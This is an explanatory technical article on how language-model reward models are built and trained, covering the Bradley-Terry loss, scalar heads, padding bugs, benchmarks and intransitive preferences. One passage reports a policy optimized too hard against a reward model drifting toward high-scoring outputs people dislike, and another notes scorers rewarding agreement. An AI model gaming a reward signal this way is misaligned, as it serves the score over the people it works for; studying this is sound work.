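# How Language-Model Reward Models Are Built: Scalar Scores, Ratings, Pairwise Judgments and Tools

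## What is a reward model and what is it used for?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people would prefer a given response to a given prompt. It takes text, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and usually outputs a single number, called the score. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model to write better ones. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The language model whose responses are scored is called the policy.

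### Learning preferences from data

A program can easily check whether a chess engine has won, but there is no such test for a good summary or a helpful reply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer could write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but a robot that maximizes it will often do something its owner did not want. People can still recognize a well-scrambled egg. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to help most where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

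A hand-written formula can be a poor judge of quality, as research on summarization shows. Researchers had long graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with human choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE matched the human choice about 57% of the time when the summaries came from an ordinary fine-tuned model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from better models trained on human feedback. On these harder comparisons, the paper's reward models still matched the human choice 62% of the time.

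Training requires far more grades than people can practically provide. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their policies on two million sampled responses. For their simpler tasks, 5,000 human judgments were enough to train a reward model that could grade all those responses.

Those judgments make up a preference dataset. Each record has a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons in which the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are two short summaries of it. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn; the worker picked one and the conversation continued from there. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences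 and weighted the rest equally. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at once, which saves reading time because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Labels can also come from an automatic check or another language model.

Human labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues' researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Even an excellent reward model will therefore disagree with many of the labels in such datasets.

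### Picking responses and training policies

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy generates n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues usually set n to 16. This method doesn't change the policy, but it requires generating n responses for every one the user sees.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy produces on its first attempt the sort of answer that best-of-n would have found only by sampling several responses. Developers also use reward models to filter training data.

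A reward model's score only approximates what people want, so a policy trained to maximize it can drift toward responses that score well but that people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by optimizing a series of policies against one reward model, each more strongly than the last, and asking people to judge the resulting summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. To limit the drift, they subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's output becomes less like that of the model it started from.

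### Tokens, hidden states and the output layer

The reward models described here start from a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each input token into a vector of 1,280 numbers and passes the vectors through 36 layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. A token's final vector is its hidden state. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole input, because information flows only forward through the text.

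In a language model, an output layer then converts that last hidden state into 50,257 numbers, one for each possible next token, and the model draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. The network without its output layer is called the backbone. It is useful for building a reward model because pretraining has already fitted it to an enormous amount of text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common design, in which a small layer called a scalar head takes the last token's hidden state and returns one number.

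### The Bradley-Terry model

The dataset holds choices between two responses, while the network outputs a score for one. The Bradley-Terry model connects them. If the responses A and B to some prompt have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

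Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The formula assumes, among other things, that people's choices reflect one consistent ranking.

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 people in 100 would choose A.

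Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For one record, the quantity to minimize is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

If the labeler in the example chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and the training step pulls the two scores together more than four times as strongly as it would have pushed them apart after a vote for A. The network learns scores that make the observed choices likely, without being given target scores.

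Adding 100 to both scores gives A 102.0 and B 100.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. This is true of any constant, so the zero point can't be determined from the data. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a record always answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0, while Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1.

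The difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues tested these predictions by grouping pairs of responses by score difference and counting how often the crowdworker had picked the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results closely followed the logistic curve that converts score differences into probabilities. When the training data also included comparisons about harmfulness, the predicted probabilities were slightly too close to 50%.

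### A short history

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strength of tournament players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Tournament ratings estimate a separate strength for each player, so they cannot rate a newcomer who has not yet played. Christiano and colleagues instead had a neural network compute the score from the behavior itself, so that it could rate behavior nobody had yet compared. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between video clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model in 2019. When the model was trained to continue a text in a requested style, people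 preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time, but the summarizers trained in the same project mostly copied sentences from the source. A year later Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labelers and produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written originals. Ouyang and colleagues then used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. People preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert (2026) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

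### Four design choices

A scalar head trained on comparisons is the default, but developers can depart from it in four ways.

Reward models differ in how many responses they take as input. A model that takes one response at a time must give it a score that can be compared with the score of any competing response. If the input contains two responses, the model can compare them directly, but its verdict applies only to that pair.

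They can also replace the score with a probability that A beats B, or with a vector from which that probability is calculated.

Most datasets have labels that record which of two responses is better, while others have absolute ratings, such as a score on a five-point scale. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent, fine-grained ratings. But ratings have the advantage of recording how good each response is, rather than only which is better.

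Finally, reward models differ in whether they have access to anything outside their weights, such as a search engine. Bai and colleagues report a case where their reward models compared two responses to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (270 is the number needed to win; the total is 538). The reward models strongly favored the fluent one. Access to a search engine might have helped, since a search would have turned up the right figure.

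| Design | Responses per input | Output | Labels | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-trained scorer | One | A score | Which of two is better | None |
| Regression reward model | One | A score | Absolute ratings | None |
| Joint pairwise model | Two | Probability that one beats the other | Which of two is better | None |
| Preference embedding | One | A vector | Which of two is better | None |
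| Tool-augmented reward model | One or two | A score or a verdict | Varies | Search results, output of programs |

Surveys tend to use a different main division. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates "discriminative" models, which have a linear head and return a number, from generative ones. A generative reward model is a language model that writes reasoning or a critique before it gives its verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the same division and also classifies models by how many responses they judge at once. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds implicit reward models, which have no separate scorer and derive the reward from other signals, such as the policy's own probabilities.

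### What accuracy on RewardBench measures

The same test works for all of these designs, because each can be used to pick the better of two responses. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,985 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as working code and the same code with a bug, because disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on older test sets to between 60% and 70%. A scorer rates the two responses separately and is correct if the chosen one gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and random guessing gets 50%.

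*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and models score about 20 points lower on it. It has one correct response and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not their spacing. A model that gives the better response 5.1 and the worse one 5.0 gets the same credit as one that gives them 9 and −9, although the two would give a policy very different training signals. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 also measures spacing. Its prompts have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model does well if every right answer scores above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

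## How is a pretrained transformer turned into a scorer?

Developers build a comparison-trained scorer by replacing a pretrained transformer's output layer with a scalar head and keeping the rest of the model. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the original output layer has 50,257 × 1,280 weights, or about 64 million. The scalar head has 1,280 weights and at most one added constant.

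The recipe has changed little since Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT in 2022. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven open backbones from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 26 million comparisons with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and their 8B Llama model beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. They had some reason to keep that loss, because among existing reward models derived from one 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scorer, the original had a higher average score than every variant with a modified loss. They don't extend that finding to other model families.

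### From a conversation to a number

The first step is to join the prompt and the response into one text using the backbone's chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. The Skywork backbones are chat models already trained with their own templates, so bare text would not match the format they learned. Small formatting errors matter too. Skywork's sample code for its V2 models applies the template and then deletes the start-of-text marker, because the tokenizer would otherwise add a second one.

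The backbone then processes the whole text in a single pass without generating any text, so scoring a response takes much less computing time than generating one. The 8B Llama backbone passes the text through 32 layers and produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token.

The scorer keeps the hidden state of the last real token and discards the others. The scalar head multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

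$$r = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{4096}h_{4096} + b.$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of learned weights and b is an optional constant. McCormick (2025) points out that the head is small, with only as many weights as a single token's vector has numbers. Developers rarely write the head themselves. Hugging Face's transformers library, the standard software for open models, can load a backbone as a text classifier, and Skywork's example code sets the number of classes to one. The classifier's single output is the score.

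The vector w is also a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far the hidden state lies in that direction. Information about the response that the backbone encodes in perpendicular directions does not affect the score.

### Why the last token?

The head takes the last token's hidden state as input because most current language models process text from left to right, so no earlier hidden state can reflect the whole text. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) relies on this property to extract one hidden state for each of several responses without averaging over tokens.

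With a chat template, the last token is normally a marker that ends the response. The head then always reads the hidden state of the same token, so any difference between two hidden states comes from the text before it. If the marker is missing, the head reads the state of whatever token came last, perhaps a full stop or part of a word. The head wasn't trained on such states, so its score may depend on where the text stopped. Cutting off long responses causes the same problem. Liu and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per conversation, enough to keep most of their data whole.

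Padding causes a less visible error. To process several texts at once, software puts them in a rectangular grid and fills the short rows with padding tokens, so the code has to work out where each text ends. Some classifiers in the transformers library used to find the last token's position by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. For example, if a text of five tokens sits in a row with positions 0 to 7, the formula gives position 4. That is correct when the padding is on the right, because the text fills positions 0 to 4. If the padding is on the left, the text fills positions 3 to 7 and position 4 holds its second token, so the head would score an answer when the model had processed only two tokens of the question.

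The library's developers corrected this for most models in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*. BioGPT kept the old formula until *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. According to the description of that fix, the code had "silently" returned wrong outputs and a wrong loss. Because the program doesn't crash, training continues on the wrong token.

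Even when the code counts correctly, the head can read the wrong token, because some tokenizers use the same token for padding and for the end of a text. Code that skips the padding then also skips the real end marker, and the head reads the token before it. This probably does little harm if it happens in both training and use, but if it happens in only one, the scorer will read from a position it wasn't trained to read from.

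### One training step

Suppose the scorer gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the labeler's choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. The derivatives of the loss determine how strongly this pair changes the network:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\, r(\text{chosen})} = -(1 - 0.622) = -0.378, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\, r(\text{rejected})} = +0.378.$$

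The gradient weight of 0.378 is the probability the model gave to the labeler choosing the other response. If the chosen response had scored 4 points higher than the other, the weight would have been 0.018, so most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

A toy model with only two numbers in its hidden state is enough to follow the update. Let the chosen response have the hidden state (2, 1) and the rejected one (1, 1), and let the head's weights be (0.5, 0.2). The scores are then 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, as above. The training step changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two hidden states, which is (1, 0):

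$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.1 \times 0.378 \times (1, 0) = (0.538,\ 0.2).$$

The factor 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The new scores are about 1.276 and 0.738, which raises the probability of the labeler's choice to 0.631 and lowers the loss to 0.460. The second weight stays the same because the two responses have the same second number. The rejected response's score also rises, which can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores.

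If the developer also trains the backbone, the same 0.378 scales the gradients for its 32 layers. The update moves the chosen response's hidden state along the direction w and the rejected response's hidden state against it. In practice, each training step averages the gradients over many pairs. Liu and colleagues used batches of 10,240 pairs in their final runs, which took about 35% less training compute than batches of 256 and made no difference to the finished models.

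### Training on a whole ranking

Ouyang and colleagues had rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. At first they split these into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together, but the model overfitted within a single pass over the data. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text in eight separate updates and start to memorize it.

Their solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. For a ranking of nine, the backbone runs once on each response and produces nine scores. The loss compares those scores in all 36 combinations and takes the average:

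$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse})\big),$$

where K is the number of responses and the fraction divides by the number of pairs, K(K−1)/2. The model then makes one update that reflects the entire ranking. The top response gets eight pushes up, the bottom one gets eight pushes down, and the pushes on the fifth partly cancel. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

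This method improved accuracy on held-out data and saved compute, because 36 comparisons needed only nine runs of the backbone. Each batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons. The model still overfit on a second pass over the data and became clearly worse on new examples, so Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one pass. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference.

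They also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters. It could reach a lower loss on held-out data than the 6B model, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have required far more compute. The 6B model led to equally strong policies in their early experiments.

### Training only the head

The simplest head is a linear layer, but some scorers use a small neural network instead. *You Only Judge Once* uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them, chosen from five candidates. A small network should help more when the backbone is frozen, because the head then has to work with whatever hidden state the pretrained model computes. If the backbone is also trained, its last layers can learn to arrange the hidden state so that a weighted sum is enough.

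Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, needed a scorer that took little compute for experiments on a single consumer graphics card. They froze a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, compressed its weights to 4 bits each and trained only a small network on top. This network, which has about 1 million weights, reduces the 2,048 numbers of the last hidden state to 512 and then to one score. After three passes over 8,000 pairs from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, the scorer picked the chosen response in 60% to 61% of pairs.

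That is a weak result, particularly because Rane and colleagues measured it on data the head had trained on. Accuracy on new pairs would probably be no higher. The fully trained 6B reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched the choices of labelers who had contributed to the models' training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 70% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different data, and the frozen scorer also had a far smaller backbone, few examples and a limit of 512 tokens per text. The noise in Bai and colleagues' labels also limits how well any scorer can do on them.

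*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives better evidence for frozen backbones. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probes, which are linear heads on a frozen model, in models that read both images and text. A probe on an earlier layer beat a probe on the last layer at every backbone size. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning caught up with the earlier-layer probe only at 8 billion parameters and above. On another, it was still behind at 32 billion, although that training run had stopped early, at step 150 of 400. The last layers of a language model prepare its prediction of the next word, which may be why they work less well for judging quality. The frozen scorer of Rane and colleagues used the last layer, which may partly explain its weakness.

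Full fine-tuning remains the usual method, but it doesn't guarantee a good scorer for every purpose. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained scorers for culturally appropriate behavior, such as how to act as a guest in another country. Like Liu and colleagues, they fully fine-tuned Qwen3 backbones with a linear head on the last token, which allows a comparison between scorers with the same backbone and kind of head but different training data. Each team's 0.6B model chose the best of 16 responses to a set of social scenarios, and an AI judge graded the choices from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues' Skywork model averaged 3.60, the same as a random choice, while the culturally trained model averaged 3.87. The culturally trained model had an advantage because the same AI judge had produced its training labels. But on a separate benchmark with its own grading method, it also scored highest,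 with 58.9, compared with 56.9 for random choice and 54.5 for the Skywork model.

### The layer at which the preference forms

Since the head is a single direction, researchers can also apply it partway through the backbone. Each layer adds to the last token's vector, so multiplying the vector after layer 10 or 20 by the head's weights shows what the score would be at that point. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for doing this and applies it to two reward models with 32-layer Llama 3 backbones. One is an earlier Skywork model with an ordinary scalar head. The other is ArmoRM, which predicts ratings for 19 qualities and weights them according to the prompt.

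Nadaf ran both models on about 695 pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, the library tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected responses across layers and recorded the depth at which the gap first reached half its final size. Depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Pairs about | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
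|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

In the Skywork model, the gap doesn't reach half its full size until about the 29th of the 32 layers, for all four kinds of pair. ArmoRM reaches that point earlier, and the depth at which it does so varies much more from pair to pair (a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.34, against 0.06 to 0.13 for Skywork). Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's many outputs.

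That explanation is plausible, but the ArmoRM numbers are shaky. The model has no single direction that produces its score, so the library uses the average of its 19 directions, which ignores how the model weights them for each prompt. The final gaps measured this way are also tiny, so random fluctuation at an early layer can more easily reach half their size. The table fits this suspicion, because across the four rows the measured depth gets earlier as ArmoRM's final gap gets smaller, without exception. The Skywork figures show no such pattern.

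Even in Skywork, where the depth is late, the early layers may contribute to the judgment. The method detects a preference only once it points in the direction the head uses, and earlier layers may hold the same information in another form. The probes in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* could find such information because each learned its own direction for its layer.

Nadaf also tested which parts of the model affect the score. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Nadaf took one pair of responses from each of three categories, swapped the output of one part at a time between the two responses, and measured how much the score changed. Ranking the parts by this change gave a different order from ranking them by how much they add to the final sum. The average correlation between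 the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the feedforward part of the last layer contributed the most to the sum, 5.60 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the output of the first layer's feedforward part changed the score by 30.31 points. The first layer's output still mostly encodes which words are in the text, so replacing it is close to replacing the response itself. The experiment covers only three pairs per model, but it's a good reason not to assume that the layer where a preference becomes visible is the layer that computes it.

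The direction w can also show what a scorer tends to reward. Nadaf estimated directions in the Skywork model for qualities such as agreement and verbosity, and found that these two pointed partly the same way as w, with cosine similarities of 0.34 and 0.32 (1 means the same direction). Adding one unit of the agreement direction to the model's internal vectors raised the score by about one point.

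### Limits of reading left to right

Left-to-right reading is a disadvantage for a scorer because it prevents each token's hidden state from using later tokens, even though the complete response is available. If a response makes a claim at token 100 and withdraws it at token 250, the hidden state at token 100 doesn't reflect the withdrawal. Tokens after the withdrawal can take both into account, but they can't change the earlier state, and the final token's hidden state has to combine everything in one vector.

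One remedy is to read more than one token. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a scorer for research questions that passes the hidden states of the last 50 tokens to a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each. This head outperformed a simple feedforward network. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) also draws on every layer of the backbone. Its design assigns a reward to each token as the text is generated, and on that task it outperformed small networks attached to the top layer, even ones with more parameters. Neither result shows that an ordinary scorer, which needs only one number per finished response, would gain as much.

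Left-to-right reading also has an advantage. Because the state at each token depends only on the text so far, the head can produce a score for an unfinished response. In an ordinary scorer these intermediate scores mean little, since training only ever adjusts the score at the end. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes training them to predict the final score from the text so far. The final score then breaks down into a starting value and one change per token:

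$$r(x, y) = r(x, y_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} d(y_k),$$

where x is the prompt, y₀ is the response before its first token, K is the number of tokens and d(yₖ) is the change in the predicted score when token k arrives. If a safety scorer is working properly, the score should drop where the unsafe content appears, and a drop somewhere else would suggest a fault in training. These predictions are also useful in reinforcement learning. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a value model that estimates the final reward of a partly written response, and a reward model trained this way can do that job without further tuning.

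A bigger change is to use an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to the text on both sides. Language models that write from left to right are called decoders. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which builds fast classifiers rather than reward models, gives three reasons for choosing an encoder: the system never has to write text, its task benefits from reading in both directions, and training an encoder of that size takes several times less compute per token than training a decoder of similar quality. The first reason applies to every scalar reward model.

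There is some evidence from document search that the direction of attention matters, since search models also compress a text into one vector. *DRAMA* (2025) cut a Llama model down to between 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, trained it to find relevant documents, and found that it worked better when its tokens could attend in both directions. The smallest version slightly outperformed ModernBERT, a recent encoder, so a decoder's pretraining can still be useful after the left-to-right restriction is removed.

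Encoders have proved hard to turn into reward models with the usual method. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) first put a head on either a special summary token or the average of all hidden states, with disappointing results. A fill-in-the-blank format worked much better, probably because encoders learn by filling in missing words. But these models see both responses at once, while scorers on the RewardBench leaderboard see one at a time, so the results aren't directly comparable, as the paper acknowledges.

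## What does a single score per response assume about preferences?

A scorer gives each response one number, whichever layer or token its head reads. To predict people's choices from these scores, we need an assumption about how people choose, and one simple assumption leads exactly to the Bradley-Terry formula.

### From biased annotators to the logistic formula

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell the assumption out. Every response has a fixed utility r, which is the same for everyone. Each annotator adds a personal bias b, which varies from response to response, and picks the response with the higher total. An annotator therefore chooses A over B when

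$$r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B).$$

The annotator's decision involves no chance. The randomness comes from which annotator the developer happens to ask.

The share of annotators who choose A depends on how the biases are distributed. Suppose they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, in which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Write d for the difference r(A) − r(B). An annotator whose bias for A is t will choose A if the bias for B is below t + d. Averaging over all values of t, and substituting u = e⁻ᵗ, gives

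$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}e^{-e^{-t}}\, e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\,dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Gaussian biases instead give the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. After rescaling, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so the choice between them matters little. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank the responses correctly anyway. They also note that the same formula has another interpretation, in which the scores are fixed and the outcome of each comparison is random.

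Both models assume that everyone shares the same underlying utilities and that an annotator's biases for different responses are unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful. An annotator who likes long answers will favor all of them, so their biases for any two long answers will be correlated.

### What follows from using one number

Scores put all the responses to a prompt in a single order, from best to worst. Predicted preferences depend only on score differences, so the predictions for A over B and B over C determine the prediction for A over C. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Both score differences are then 1.0, so the difference between A and C is 2.0, and the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the majorities still agree with the order A, B, C.

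Statisticians distinguish three grades of this property (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*). Suppose that at least half of people prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C.

| Condition | Requirement for the share who prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two shares |
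| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two shares |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half |

Weak stochastic transitivity is enough for a ranking that agrees with every majority. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both require strong stochastic transitivity, but the 60% example satisfies only the weak version.

Ten responses form 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own preference probability. As Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters for n responses, so it has nine numbers to fit all 45 probabilities.

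Developers can also make the assumption true by how they build a dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. This happens when a strong language model writes all the chosen responses and a weak one writes all the rejected ones. The correct score for a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model was to write it than the weak model, so the score measures which model the response resembles, whether or not people like it.

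### The Condorcet example

Preferences can also violate the weak condition. The standard example bears the name of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting. Three annotators each rank the responses A, B and C:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
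| Majority | | A | B | C |

Each annotator is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one.

To predict a two-to-one split, the Bradley-Terry model needs a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would therefore have to add up to 2.08. But they always add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

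$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0.$$

The best fit gives all three responses the same score. Every label then has a gradient weight of 0.5. Response A wins three of its six comparisons and loses three, so the gradients on its score cancel, as they do for B and C. No other scores give a lower loss, because the loss is a convex function of the score differences. With equal scores, the model predicts a probability of one half for every pair, and its loss is 0.693 per label, the same as for a coin toss. A model that could predict a probability of two thirds for each majority preference would have a loss of 0.637.

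A different training loss can't solve this problem. A majority prefers another response to whichever one a ranking puts first, so every ranking gets at least one of the three majority preferences wrong. The order A, B, C gets the other two right. Best-of-n has the same problem, since two of the three annotators would have preferred some other response to the one it returns.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking every group of three responses is enough to rule out cycles. Some reward models that don't assign each response a single score can represent cycles.

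### What training recovers when the assumption fails

A scorer trained on preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus a penalty for each pair of responses. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted preference probability is from the real one, weighted by how often the dataset compares that pair. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

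If the dataset compares all pairs equally often, the resulting order has a simple description. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule. The result follows from the condition for the lowest loss, which is that each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

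$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

The left side gets larger as r(a) rises, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

This order can contradict the majority even without a cycle. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A 60% majority then prefers A to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

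The scores also depend on which pairs are compared. If the dataset in this example never compared B with C, the same annotators and the same loss would score A 0.41 above both. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies this dependence for preferences close to 50:50, where the fitted scores are a weighted least-squares approximation to the log-odds of people's choices. In its example, a model trained on labels from annotators with limited attention ranks B above A, although A is the better response on reflection.

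Okahara and colleagues split the log-odds for all pairs into a part that comes from score differences and a part that is purely cyclic. In the Condorcet example, the first part is zero. When a model is trained on win-or-lose labels, the cyclic part generally affects the scores it learns, even if the dataset compares every pair equally often. This happens because the model fits probabilities, and the logistic curve mixes the two parts when it converts log-odds to probabilities.

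Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the scorer learns to give that information low scores. But including it would raise average utility, because it would help the minority a lot while only slightly inconveniencing the majority. The learned ranking matches average utility if the differences between annotators are independent and identically distributed across responses, but in general no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone.

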